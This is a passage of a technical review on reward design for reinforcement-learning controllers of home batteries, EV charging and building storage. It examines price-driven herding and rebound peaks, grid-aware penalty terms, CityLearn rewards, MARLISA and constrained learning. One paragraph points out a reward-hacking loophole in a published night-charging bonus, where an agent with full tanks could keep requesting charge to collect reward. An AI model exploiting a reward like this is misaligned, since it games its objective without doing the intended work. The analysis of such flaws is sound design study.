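The analytical model that gave the 23-battery threshold also covers prices that respond. National residual load dips during the night, and batteries fill the dip until the price is the same in every hour in which they charge. Suppose residual load falls and rises in a V shape, by r gigawatts per hour on each side. If the batteries fill the dip to a depth of D gigawatts, they charge for 2D/r hours, and the energy they take in is the area of a triangle:

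E = ½ × (2D/r) × D = D²/r, so D = √(rE)

A neighbourhood whose batteries hold a share s of that energy charges at s × √(rE) at the bottom of the dip. It has a new peak if

s × √(rE) > B_max − B_v

where B_v is the neighbourhood's load in that hour without batteries.

In the German example, r is 3.9 GW per hour and the national fleet holds 76 GWh, so D is about 17 GW. Each of the 190,000 neighbourhoods then charges at 91 kW. With a night load of 68 kW, the total is 159 kW, below the old peak of 169 kW. The full simulation gives 163 kW.

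The condition no longer depends on charging power, because the batteries spread their charging over more hours than they need. It does not depend on the steepness of the price curve either, because equal prices mean equal residual load as long as the price rises with demand. It still depends on the timing and slope of the dip, the amount of storage in the country and the neighbourhood's share of that storage.

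If one neighbourhood alone doubled its storage, its charging power would double, but if every neighbourhood did so, local charging power would rise by only 41%, because the fleet would fill the dip more widely as well as more deeply. Hirth calculates that 57 batteries are enough to cause a new peak in a neighbourhood when the average elsewhere is 50, so one could occur where people buy batteries only slightly earlier than the rest of the country.

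The formula closely matches the simulation, but both describe the same simulated households and price model, so the match doesn't test whether real markets behave that way.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Price feedback accounts for most of the difference between the alarming and reassuring results, but its strength depends on other assumptions. The following variations from Hirth's car simulations all have price-optimised cars in half of the households.

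| Variation | Import peak, fixed prices | Import peak, responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars charge but never discharge | +119% | −6% |
| Cars in half as many neighbourhoods | +260% | +42% |
| Cars in a quarter as many neighbourhoods | +260% | +78% |
| More onshore wind (50 terawatt-hours a year) | +260% | +23% |
| Power system expected for 2035 | +264% | +43% |
| Measured household loads from Zurich | +344% | +41% |
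| Peak defined as the single highest hour | +215% | +18% |
| Constant network charge halved | +263% | +10% |
| Constant network charge doubled | +252% | +1% |

Of the factors in the table, the local concentration of cars matters most. A national price responds to the national fleet, so it protects a street with many cars no more than any other. In the extreme case, where only one neighbourhood has cars, the results are the same as with fixed prices.

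Wind weakens the feedback because it makes low-price hours more common, and extra demand raises the price less in those hours. An earlier Dutch simulation by Verzijlbergh and colleagues, which Hirth reviews, also found this pattern. Cost-minimising cars raised the peak on a local cable by 47% with 15 GW of wind but created no new peak with 2 GW. Countries that add wind power may therefore see larger rebound peaks from the same cars.

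Differences between households have little effect when prices are fixed, because every device does best by running at full power in the cheapest hour, so varying the heat pumps barely changed the result for the rural network. With responsive prices, household differences matter more, but they don't always lower the peak. The Zurich households have a more pronounced evening peak than the synthetic ones, and their peak rises by 41%.

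A constant network charge per kilowatt-hour changes the peak only slightly, but a charge that varies over the day can shift it to another time. Hein and colleagues tested a German charge that is lower from midnight to 6 AM and higher from 6 to 10 PM. With this charge, the week's highest load occurred during the low-charge hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 weeks without it. The weekly peak never fell by more than 10%, and in nine weeks it rose by more than one percentage point. A charge set in advance acts as a fixed price, as does a time-of-use tariff, which has different prices for set periods of the day.

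Under a typical real-time tariff, households receive the next day's prices in advance, and those prices don't change if everyone then charges at 2 AM. This price feedback therefore works only if electricity retailers or traders predict the charging and include it in their bids, so that the published price already reflects it. Hirth argues that they have a financial incentive to do this, because a retailer that buys too little power has to pay for the shortfall. In the car study, however, Hirth writes that anecdotal evidence suggests retailers don't yet predict the charging.

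Even with perfect prediction, a cost-only reward gives the agent no basis for choosing among charging hours once their prices are equal. Energy-only rewards have the same problem. If one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries all charge then. Retailers come to expect this and that hour becomes the most expensive, so the batteries switch to another. Hirth describes this oscillation and notes that differences between batteries, or wear costs that grow with charging power, can prevent it. The simulations avoid the issue by assuming that households follow the schedule the retailers predicted.

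The figures with responsive prices therefore apply to a market where customer demand is forecast well and cars or batteries are spread evenly across the country. Early adopters on a time-of-use tariff are closer to the fixed-price case.

### Herding in field data

Real households on such a tariff do charge together. For *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 British homes with electric cars. A typical tariff in the trial was cheapest from 11:30 PM to 5:30 AM. A commercial service scheduled each car's charging to reduce its owner's bill, without information about the load on the local network.

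The trial's homes were scattered across the country, so they could not overload a shared transformer. Samende and colleagues therefore fed the recorded charging into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes and varied the share of homes with an electric car. A new peak formed at around 1 AM once 20% of homes had one. Beyond 30%, this peak was higher than the evening peak, and at the highest ownership levels it was 2.4 to 4 times as high, depending on the network. Placing the cars near or far from the transformer made almost no difference.

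A randomised trial in Alberta, Canada, provides stronger evidence that the price signal causes the peak. According to Hirth's review, Bailey and colleagues paid car owners 3.5 cents per kWh to charge during off-peak hours. The researchers grouped the 202 participants' cars into sets of ten and calculated how often each set would have overloaded a small transformer. Overloads in off-peak hours rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled.

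Home batteries show the same behaviour. Hirth also reviews a British trial with 708 installations in low-income households, where the average household's imports peaked at 2 AM, when the cheapest period began. This peak was about 40% higher than the evening peak before the batteries were installed.

One field experiment in Hirth's review had the opposite result. At public chargers in Utrecht, the Netherlands, the share of time that transformers were congested fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. The experiment did not test price alone, because the operator combined wholesale prices with a network charge that depended on the transformer's load, and also limited how much power cars could draw at the lowest rates.

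### Carbon-only rewards

Carbon-only agents can herd, just as cost-only agents can, because all the agents in a region receive the same carbon figure. This figure is usually the average carbon intensity, which is total emissions divided by total generation. According to *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026), this average is useful for carbon accounting but is not the best guide for planning the next day's shifts in demand. It doesn't account for the grid's physical limits or for how the grid responds to large changes in load.

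Average carbon intensity can mislead agents about emissions as well as peaks. Suppose a region uses 100 MWh in each of two hours. Wind supplies 80 MWh in the first hour and 40 MWh in the second, and gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh supply the rest. The average intensity is 0.08 tonnes per MWh in the first hour and 0.24 in the second. If the agents move 10 MWh from the second hour to the first, the reward counts this as a saving of 1.6 tonnes. But the wind turbines were already at full output, so the gas plants generate 10 MWh more in the first hour and 10 MWh less in the second, and total emissions stay the same.

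Even with an updated figure, the agents would still choose the first hour because it would look cleaner, at 0.11 against 0.22. In practice, they may not receive the update in time. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) notes that consumers currently learn carbon intensity only after the fact, and studies an idealised market in which their carbon preferences help determine prices and output. Without such a market, carbon-only agents lack the feedback that can spread cost-only agents across different hours.

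### Do learned agents herd too?

The car and battery simulations all use optimisers that find the cheapest hour exactly. A learned agent may miss it, and SAC's randomness could spread the charging a little. More training should bring a cost-only agent's schedule closer to the optimiser's, and therefore closer to its neighbours' schedules.

Learned agents with a cost-based reward can also smooth the load, as the *MERLIN* experiment of 2023 showed. Nweye and colleagues scored the agent in each of the 17 houses with this hourly formula:

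r = −(1 + sign(C) × S) × |w₁C^a + w₂G^b|

C is the cost of the house's net consumption, G is its carbon emissions, and S is the battery's charge level from 0 to 1. Nweye and colleagues tested combinations of the weights w₁ and w₂ and the exponents a and b on six houses. They chose a weight of 1.0 for cost and 0.0 for carbon, with both exponents at 1, which gave the lowest emissions and the lowest average of cost and emissions of the settings they tried. On those houses, it cut costs by 22% and emissions by 13.5% compared with having no battery.

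However, the agents in *MERLIN* had little reason to all charge at the same time. The tariff had the same low price for 19 hours a day, so there was no single cheapest hour. The reward also multiplied the cost by a factor that penalized imports more when the battery was fuller, which discouraged buying power to store. In one house that produced no solar power, the agent kept the battery empty even though charging at $0.21 and discharging at $0.54 would have saved money. Nweye and colleagues warn that agents acting without coordination can shift a peak instead of reducing it.

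Other experiments with learned agents do not settle the question. Atrazhev's agents, which were rewarded for reducing cost and carbon, produced high shared peaks, but the floor in their reward may have caused those peaks. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) compares two types of independent learned agents that charge cars under dynamic prices. Each agent acts on local information such as the price, the car's charge level and its time constraints. If the fleet cannot affect the price, an agent cannot infer from this information how many of its neighbours are charging.

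*MARL-iDR* (2023) reports a clearer rebound among learned agents, though they responded to payments for cutting demand instead of a varying price. On one simulated summer day, the households reduced their consumption during the afternoon peak. After the payments stopped, demand peaked again at 90.7 kW around 7 PM, above the target but below the original peak of 102.7 kW.

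## Which reward terms have designers added to reduce ramps and peaks?

Energy-only, cost-only and carbon-only rewards score each hour separately, regardless of the previous hour's load or the neighbours' current load. A grid-aware reward adds a term for the shape of the load. This term might penalise changes in load, the square of the load, each new daily peak, a low load factor, or the product of a building's load and the district's.

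The two tied schedules for the example house illustrate these terms. With a lossless battery, the even release gives hourly loads of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 kW, and the uneven release gives 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 kW. In the table, E_t is the house's net load, and M_t is the highest load earlier in the day, starting from zero. D_t is the load of a district made up of the house and one neighbour that draws a steady 1 kW.

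| Penalty | Formula | Even release | Uneven release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped energy use | max(E_t, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Change in load | \|E_t − E_(t−1)\| | 0.5 | 4 |
| Squared load | E_t² | 1 | 4 |
| New daily peak | max(0, E_t − M_t) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Low load factor | 1 − average load ÷ highest load | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Building load × district load | E_t × D_t | 3 | 6 |

Any of the five added terms breaks the tie in favour of the even release, however small its weight.

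### What each term encourages

The penalty on changes in load, summed over a day, equals the ramping measure, so it also doesn't depend on how steep each climb is. Designers can penalize steep climbs more by squaring each change, so that a 5 kW rise in a single hour adds 25 to the penalty, while five steps of 1 kW add only 5. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) uses a ramping term in CityLearn, with one weight for energy cost and another for fluctuations in load.

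Squaring the load penalizes each additional kilowatt-hour more as consumption rises. At a load of E, one more kilowatt-hour adds about 2E to the penalty, so charging a battery with 90% efficiency reduces the total penalty whenever a later load would be more than 11% above the current one. Over four hours, a steady 2 kW load scores 16, while loads of 1, 1, 3 and 3 kW score 20. But squaring ignores the order of the hours, so loads of 1, 3, 1 and 3 kW also score 20, despite having three times the ramping.

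The penalties on new peaks also add up to a simple total, the day's highest load, because each penalty is the amount by which the load exceeds its previous maximum. In *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026) use this kind of penalty for a battery at a solar plant. They apply it to the battery's own power because they want to use a smaller battery. They keep the penalty linear because new peaks are rare, and squaring would leave almost no signal for a moderate one. If a new peak exceeds the old one by a tenth of the battery's rated power, the linear penalty is 0.1 and the squared penalty only 0.01.

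Load factor is awkward to use as an hourly reward because it can't be calculated until the day or month is over. If the agent receives it at the end of a 730-hour month, a discount factor of 0.99 per hour reduces it to 0.07% of its full value in the first hour. A daily load factor is discounted far less, so it is more practical.

Multiplying the building's load by the district's is useful when neighbours draw power at different times. Suppose the neighbour draws 4 kW in every hour except the fourth, when it draws nothing. The even release now scores 7 and the uneven release 4, because the house draws its power in the hour when the neighbour draws none. The uneven release is also better for the district, with a peak of 4 kW instead of 4.5 and ramping of 4 kW instead of 8.5. Squaring the house's own load would still give the even release the better score.

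### What the agent has to observe

A ramp penalty depends on the previous hour's net load, so the agent needs to observe that load. Suppose the example house would draw 1 kW without its battery. If the previous net load was 0.5 kW, the agent can avoid a ramp by discharging the battery at 0.5 kW. If it was 3 kW, the agent has to charge at 2 kW to avoid one. An agent with no memory and no access to the previous load must do the same thing in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, its ramps will average at least 1.25 kW, no matter how long it trains.

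The new-peak penalty depends on the running maximum in the same way. Drawing 3 kW incurs no penalty if the load has already reached 4 kW that day, but a penalty of 2 if the maximum so far is 1 kW. If the agent can't observe the maximum, the penalty seems to come and go at random, which makes it harder for the critics to estimate the value of an action. Omidi and colleagues give their agent the previous power sent to the grid, the battery's running peak, and the time of day.

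CityLearn users can include a building's own net consumption among the observations, which wasn't possible in the first competition, according to Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues. A reward term for the district's ramps or peaks needs the combined load of all the buildings. A central agent can add this up from the individual meters. Independent agents would need the designer to supply the district's load and its running maximum, because neither is among the observations that Nweye and colleagues list for version 2.

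### CityLearn's built-in rewards

CityLearn's documentation gives five reward formulas. With the symbols used above, and S for the charge level of a storage device from 0 to 1, they are:

| Reward | Hourly score for one building |
|---|---|
| Default | min(−E_t, 0) |
| Cubed | min(−E_t³, 0) |
| MARL | sign(−E_t) × 0.01 × E_t² × max(0, D_t) |
| Solar penalty | −(1 + sign(E_t) × S) × \|E_t\|, added up over the storage devices |
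| Comfort | Minus the distance from the thermostat setting, squared or cubed when it is large |

None of these reward formulas has a term for changes in load or for new peaks. The cubed reward discourages high loads, and Nweye and colleagues describe a general version in which the user sets the exponent. Only the MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning) formula includes the district's load. Later versions of CityLearn may offer more choice, since ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of CityLearn* mentions reward functions among the additions in version 2.4.0.

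The cubed reward can make agents smooth each house's load even when the district's combined load is already steady. Suppose one house draws 1 kW and then 3 kW, while its neighbour draws 3 kW and then 1 kW. Their combined load is 4 kW in both hours. But each house scores −28, and with a 90% efficient battery it can improve that to about −17 by evening out its own load. If both houses do this, the district draws 4.1 kW in each hour instead of 4.

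The MARL reward avoids this by making each building's penalty proportional to the district's load. A building that exports while the district is importing gets a positive score, and when the district is exporting, every building scores zero. The proportional penalty addresses the rebound peak on the street with 20 electric cars. If every car charges at 7 kW at 2 AM, the street draws 150 kW and each car's penalty is 0.01 × 7² × 150 = 73.5. A car that moved alone to 3 AM, when the street would otherwise draw 10 kW, would cut its penalty to 8.3.

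However, squaring the building's load gives a building that already covers its own needs little reward for using its battery to help its neighbours. When the district is drawing 50 kW, a house that cuts its load from 3 to 2 kW improves its score by 2.5, while a house that goes from zero to exporting 1 kW improves its score by only 0.5, although both changes help the district equally.

### MARLISA

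The MARL reward does not guarantee that the cars will spread out their charging. All 20 agents have the same incentive to avoid 2 AM, and if they all move to 3 AM, the peak will too. To prevent this, each agent needs some way to predict what the others will do.

*Marlisa* (Vazquez-Canteli, Henze and Nagy, 2020) combines a reward of this kind with shared predictions. Each building has its own agent, whose reward mixes an individual goal with a collective one. In the version built into CityLearn, the building's own load represents the individual goal and the district's load represents the collective one. The agents choose their actions in sequence, in a leader-follower arrangement. Each predicts its own electricity consumption and shares the prediction, so the agents exchange very little information, all of it anonymous.

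In tests on four groups of nine simulated buildings, each group in a different climate, MARLISA cut the average daily peak by 15% and ramping by 35%, and raised the load factor by 10%, compared with a manually optimised rule-based controller. It outperformed that controller within a year of simulated operation and stabilised in less than two. Using the rules to guide it during the first year improved its early results because it no longer had to start with random actions.

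MARLISA also did better than independent agents with the same reward function, so some of the improvement must come from how the agents coordinate rather than from the collective term.

### Bonuses for charging at night

Kathirgamanathan, Twardowski and colleagues combined grid-aware reward terms with hand-written hints in *A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2020). They used one SAC agent to control the hot- and chilled-water tanks in nine buildings, and came second in the first CityLearn competition.

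Their reward has three parts. The first, a "virtual price signal", multiplies each building's load by the district's load, D_t, and by 0.005, then adds up the results. The building loads add up to D_t, so for a central agent this part equals 0.005 × D_t². The published formula adds this term, which would reward high consumption, but the paper's text describes it as a penalty on peaks, so the sign was presumably negative in practice.

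The other parts of the reward depend on the time of day. Between 10 PM and noon, the agent gains 1,000 if its average action charges the tanks by more than a tenth of their capacity, and loses 1,000 if that action discharges them. Between noon and 8 PM, it loses 1,000 if its average action charges them. These amounts are large, since the squared-load penalty reaches 1,000 only when the district draws about 447 kW. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues then scale and clip the total to between −1 and 1.

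The discount factor may explain why the agent needed such hints. At 0.9 per hour, a benefit 12 hours away keeps only 28% of its weight, so the squared-load term alone would give the agent little incentive to fill the tanks at midnight for use the next day.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tested the agent in four climates on the competition's practice buildings and in four more tests on its final, unseen buildings. The figures are ratios to the results of a rule-based controller that charges the tanks at night and discharges them during the day.

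| Measure | Range over all eight tests | Average of the four final tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ramping | 0.735–0.860 | 0.81 |
| Average daily peak | 0.849–0.991 | 0.97 |
| 1 − load factor | 0.881–1.017 | 0.99 |
| Annual peak | 0.986–1.187 | 1.06 |
| Electricity use | 1.013–1.019 | 1.02 |

The agent's overall score in the final tests was 0.967, and nearly all of the improvement came from ramping. The other four measures averaged 1.007, slightly worse than the rule-based baseline. Part of the ramping result may reflect that baseline, because a controller that follows the clock can switch the tanks in all nine buildings at the same hour.

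The annual peak grew in six of the eight tests, including by 18.7% in the Atlanta climate. A squared-load term gives the agent only a weak incentive to prevent this, because a peak 18.7% higher raises the penalty by 41% for only one of the year's 8,760 hours. Clipping could weaken the incentive further, since all loads beyond the cut-off would score −1.

Electricity use rose by 1.3–1.9%. Storage losses make some increase likely, but smoothing the load doesn't have to raise total electricity use. The competition's winning agent had lower ramping than rule-based control in all four final tests and used 1–2% less electricity.

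The night bonus also has a loophole because, as published, it depends on the action the agent requests, not on how much energy the tanks take in. An agent with full tanks could keep requesting a charge until noon and collect 1,000 every hour. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues don't report whether this form of reward hacking happened. They also didn't train an agent without the bonuses, so their results can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the squared load. They warn that the hand-made hints may limit how well the agent adapts to districts with very different demand.

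### A peak reward without a peak term

A reward can also be called grid-aware without being so. In *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, Nweye and Nagy (2024) trained SAC agents for several goals in simulated homes in Austin, Texas. The agents trained on 13 days in June, repeated 150 times, and were tested on the next 17 days.

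The agent meant to reduce peaks controlled batteries in two homes. Its reward was −max(P, 0), where P is the homes' combined load. This is an energy-only reward for the district, clipped at zero when P is negative. The penalty is linear in positive load, so an extra kilowatt adds the same penalty at a peak as at any other time, although Nweye and Nagy reason that penalising high demand also penalises peaks.

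The agent lowered the daily peak on four of the 17 test days and raised it on three, compared with the same homes and solar panels without battery control. A simple rule that charged the batteries steadily before 6 AM and discharged them steadily until 11 PM lowered the peak on ten days and never raised it. Neither controller reduced the highest peak of the test.

Another agent was meant to reduce cost, and its reward did include the electricity price multiplied by consumption, which Nweye and Nagy wanted to reduce. It controlled the battery in one of the homes and cut the bill by 6.7%, while a rule-based controller with the same goal cut it by 2.3%. The agent learned to charge the battery when electricity was cheap and discharge it mainly between 3 and 6 PM, when electricity was most expensive.

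The two agents can't be ranked on peaks, because Nweye and Nagy measured only cost and emissions for the cost-trained one. Its peaks seem worth measuring, because it filled and emptied the battery within a few hours, and the battery can charge at 3.3 kW, about three times the home's average load before subtracting solar output. If a whole street of homes charged this way, they could produce the same kind of night peak as price-optimised cars.

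### How the added terms can fail

Load factor improves when the average load rises, even if the extra electricity does nothing useful. Suppose a house draws 1, 1, 1 and 3 kW over four hours, which gives a load factor of 0.5. If the agent needlessly runs a 1 kW electric heater for the first three hours, the loads become 2, 2, 2 and 3 kW and the load factor rises to 0.75. The house uses 9 kWh instead of 6, and its peak is still 3 kW.

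A ramp penalty can reward the same waste, because running the heater reduces ramping from 2 to 1 kW. Adding an energy term prevents this if the designer penalizes 1 kW of ramping less than 3 kWh of energy use. A squared-load penalty discourages the waste without an energy term, because running the heater raises the total squared load from 12 to 21.

A penalty on new peaks has no effect below the highest load already reached. If the oven and the water heater push a house to 5 kW at 8 AM, the agent can draw up to 5 kW for the rest of the day without further penalty, including in the evening, when the grid is under most strain. Penalizing the monthly maximum is worse, because one morning's peak can allow the same load without penalty for weeks.

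A reward term can use a fixed power limit that applies all day. *MuFlex* (2025), which describes a simulation platform for groups of buildings, gives the agent a positive reward while the buildings' combined power stays under a set limit and a squared penalty when it goes over. If the limit is too low, the buildings will exceed it on every hot afternoon whatever the agent does, and if it is too high, it will never affect the agent's choices.

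Ramp penalties can discourage a fast response that the grid needs. Suppose a district draws a steady 20 kW, and demand in the surrounding town rises by 10 kW in an hour as the sun sets. If the district's batteries cut its load to 10 kW, power stations don't have to change their output, but the agent is penalized for a 10 kW change. If the batteries do nothing, the penalty is zero and the power stations have to supply the extra 10 kW. The same problem arises if a utility asks the district to cut its load by 10 kW for one hour, since the drop and the recovery add 20 kW to its ramping.

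Designers can reduce this conflict by measuring ramps in the load that affects the grid. In the study by Omidi and colleagues, the battery has to change its power quickly when clouds pass over the solar panels. Their ramp limit applies to the combined output of the panels and battery, so the battery can change its power as fast as necessary. A district's reward could similarly penalise changes in the load of the whole local network, or suspend the penalty when the grid operator asks for a response.

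### Choosing the weights

A ramp weight is the number of kilowatt-hours the designer would give up to reduce ramping by 1 kW. In the six-hour house, the agent can store 1 kWh of the solar surplus, half in each of the first two hours, and use it to reduce the evening spike in the fourth. With a battery efficiency of 90%, this wastes 0.1 kWh and reduces ramping by 2.3 kW. Under the signed energy reward, the agent gains from using the battery once the ramp weight exceeds 0.1 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.043. From there up to a weight of about 0.14, it should store just over half of the surplus, which is enough to remove the spike, and above 0.14 it should store all of it.

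In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) study comfort penalties in commercial buildings. They find that a penalty secures comfort when its weight is above what economists call the shadow price, the marginal cost of meeting the comfort requirement, and that the controller sacrifices comfort when the weight is below it.

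Designers often set weights by trial and error. The weights in *MuFlex* are 0.5 for power demand, 1 for comfort and 2 for exceeding the peak limit, chosen through repeated tests of the controller's performance. A more systematic approach is to train agents with a range of weights, plot energy use against ramping for each, and let the grid operator or the building's owner choose a point on the curve. This requires many training runs, with several random seeds for each weight.

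Training can also adjust the weight automatically. The designer sets a limit on average ramping, and the weight rises while ramping is above the limit and falls while it is below. A limit in kilowatts is easier to discuss with a grid operator than an abstract weight. Chen and colleagues tried this for comfort, not ramping, using agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents with a fixed weight never learned to keep the rooms comfortable, while those with an adjustable weight overtook the alternatives after long training. The longest runs included only two agents per method.

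In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) show that a language model can also propose the weights. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to write a reward function as a weighted sum of performance measures, trained SAC agents with it, and gave the model the results so it could revise the function. They ran three rounds, with five random seeds per round, on the same five Californian homes as in their PIRS experiment. In the third round, the model also received scores for how comfortable different groups of occupants would be, and it put more weight on using solar power and on the batteries' charge level.

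The experiment doesn't show how the rewards affect the grid, because Zaregarizi and Yavari report no figures for ramping or peaks. Their only energy result is a cost index that combines purchased electricity, unused solar power and deviations in battery charge. The index fell from 1.218 in the first two rounds to 1.179 in the third, while a manually designed rule-based controller scored 1.125. The improvement of 0.039 is about the size of the variation between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.037 and 0.057. If the language model never receives ramping figures, its revisions could increase ramping without anyone noticing. Zaregarizi and Yavari also cite earlier work in which rewards written by language models rose during training while the buildings' energy performance got worse.

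### Why weights may not transfer

A ramp weight that works in one house can have no effect in another. If the battery in the six-hour house returned 80% of its energy instead of 90%, storing 1 kWh would waste 0.2 kWh and reduce ramping by 2.1 kW. The threshold weight would rise from 0.043 to 0.095. With a ramp weight of 0.07, an agent would use the 90% battery to smooth the evening spike but leave the 80% battery idle.

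Chen and colleagues measured this effect for comfort. Their controller plans ahead using a model of the building instead of learning a policy, so incomplete training can't explain the results. The best comfort weight scored 0.2% better than a strict comfort requirement on 30 training scenarios but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. The shortfall reached 11.6% in Phoenix, though the weight still worked in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight about a third as large was 7.5% worse than the strict requirement on the training scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings.

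A comfort weight ten times the best one worked equally well in both sets. Once every room is within its comfort range, a higher weight changes nothing. This doesn't carry over directly to ramps, which can be reduced further until the load is perfectly flat, so a very high ramp weight would make the agent use more and more energy for small improvements.

The appropriate weights also depend on district size. A group of 100 identical houses uses 100 times as much energy as one house, but its squared load is 10,000 times as high. A weight on squared load chosen for one house would therefore make that term 100 times too strong, relative to energy use, for the whole group. When the houses' loads differ, some of their ramps cancel out, so total ramps grow more slowly than energy use and a ramp weight chosen for one house would tend to be too weak. Dividing each term by its value under a baseline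 controller corrects for size but not for differences in batteries, buildings or weather.

Even a reward without adjustable weights can work in one place and fail in another. Nweye and colleagues used the solar penalty reward to train agents in simulated neighbourhoods in three US states, where every home had a battery, solar panels and a hot-water tank. The agents cut daily peaks by an average of 8% in the Californian neighbourhood and 42% in the Texan one. In Vermont, they charged and discharged storage irregularly, left much of the battery capacity unused, and produced almost the same load as homes without storage.

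## Can limits and coordination outside the reward keep peaks down?

A shared cable or transformer carries the combined load of the buildings behind it, and an agent that manages one building can lower that building's peak while raising the combined peak. Suppose two buildings share a cable over a three-hour period, and each has a lossless 2 kWh battery. Building A's battery starts and ends full, and building B's starts and ends empty.

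| Schedule | Building A (kW) | Building B (kW) | Combined (kW) | Combined peak (kW) | Coincidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries idle | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 5 | 5, 2, 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Each lowers its own peak | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 3 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Planned together | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the second row, each agent cuts its building's peak from 5 to 3 kW, the lowest its battery allows. But both batteries charge in the middle hour, so the combined peak rises to 6 kW. In the third row, each building peaks at 4 kW, yet the combined load is flat. Flatter individual loads are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low combined peak. Two flat loads would add up to a flat one, but flattening each load here would take bigger batteries, and a flat load can still be too high. If both buildings drew a steady 5 kW, their combined 10 kW would overload an 8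 kW cable in every hour.

Building A's agent can't avoid the clash if it observes only its own meter and battery. Its observations would be the same if building B used nothing after the first hour, in which case charging in the middle hour would be harmless.

The coincidence factor is the combined peak divided by the sum of the individual peaks, and it equals 1 when every building peaks at once. In Hirth's simulations of home batteries with fixed prices, the coincidence factor for imports rose by about two thirds.

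Electricity bills can penalise either kind of peak. *Maximizing On-Bill Savings through Battery Management Optimization* (Carmona, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that many commercial and industrial customers pay one charge for their own highest load and another for their load when the whole system peaks. The first charge would favour the 6 kW schedule above, but it can still flatten the combined load reasonably well across many homes with different habits. *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting* (2020) reports that scheduling each household's battery separately, under a tariff based on that household's daily maximum, made the combined load flatter, although a shallow peak appeared at night.

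### A cap with an adjustable surcharge

The self-adjusting weight that Chen and colleagues tried for comfort is an example of constrained reinforcement learning, which can also limit a district's electricity use. The agents minimise cost while keeping average use below a cap c, and the weight becomes a surcharge λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on the electricity price p. If a building draws e from the grid in an hour, its agent's reward is

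r = −(p + λ) × e

The surcharge then rises if the building used more than an equal share of the cap, and falls if it used less:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (e − c/N))

N is the number of buildings and α sets the speed of adjustment.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, May 2026) applies this method to buildings with solar panels and batteries, using data from CityLearn. Each agent decides how much of its building's demand to meet from the grid, how much from the battery and how much to postpone. A second multiplier discourages it from postponing demand forever. The agents observe both multipliers and train on a wide range of values, so a trained agent can respond when the multipliers change. This matters because good fixed values are hard to find. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tried 414 fixed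 pairs, and only seven kept to the cap without a growing backlog of demand.

Equal shares of a cap can be too small for some buildings even when the total is sufficient. Suppose three houses need 2, 2 and 6 kW on average under a cap of 12 kW. Together they need only 10 kW, but the third house can't stay within its 4 kW share without postponing demand indefinitely, so its surcharge keeps rising. The method therefore moves neighbours' surcharges closer together every hour, which lets the first two houses' spare capacity offset the third's excess.

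The main experiment had seven buildings, two of which needed twice as much electricity as the others, and a cap of 27% of peak demand. Over 3,000 hours, combined grid use averaged 44.89 kWh per hour against a cap of 47.14 kWh, and all ten runs met the cap. Costs were within 0.1% of those with a central coordinator that observed the total. Without exchanging surcharges, the agents still met the cap, but only by postponing more and more demand. The surcharges also converged with 1,000 agents.

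### Can a cap on the average limit the peak?

A cap on average use limits how often high loads can occur, but not how high they can go. If the load is never negative, it can reach k times the cap in at most one hour out of every k. The cap in this experiment implies a peak demand of about 175 kW. A district that drew 175 kW every fourth hour and 1.6 kW in the other three would average just under 45 kW and meet the cap while repeatedly reaching the original peak.

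The surcharge has the same weakness, because once it settles, it adds the same amount to the price of a kilowatt-hour at all hours. That makes it an energy-only penalty whose weight the algorithm finds automatically. The surcharge responds to recent use, but slowly. With the experiment's α of 0.01, a building that exceeds its share by 10 kWh in one hour raises its own surcharge by 0.1, and only after the peak has happened.

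Amaya-Corredor and colleagues accept this and write that average limits suit systems in which momentary spikes are acceptable. If spikes are the problem, designers can apply the same method to the overload, max(0, load − limit), and require it to average zero. Overload is never negative, so it can average zero only if the load never exceeds the limit. With a limit of 47.14 kW, the alternating district above would have an average overload of about 32 kW and fail this requirement.

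Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) constrain overload in this way in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*. Their SAC agent controls public car chargers behind shared transformers. The operator buys a charging profile a day ahead, and the agent tries to follow it without overloading a transformer or leaving cars short of charge. They compare the agent with Round-Robin, a rule that charges cars in turn regardless of the transformers' limits.

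| Simulated site | Controller | Overload (kWh per day) | Days with overload | Average charge at departure (% of expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District, 600 charging ports | Round-Robin | 3.59 | 77% | 95.9 |
| District, 600 charging ports | Learned agent | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 98.9 |
| One 42 kW transformer | Round-Robin | 1.86 | 49% | 97.4 |
| One 42 kW transformer | Learned agent | 0.0014 | 0.6% | 98.5 |

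On the single transformer, the agent followed the purchased profile less closely than Round-Robin, with a 22% larger error. In the district, fixed penalties set by hand did as well as the adjustable multiplier, and in shorter runs on the single transformer, one fixed pair of penalties served drivers better. The advantage of the adjustable multiplier is that the designer doesn't have to search for suitable weights at each site.

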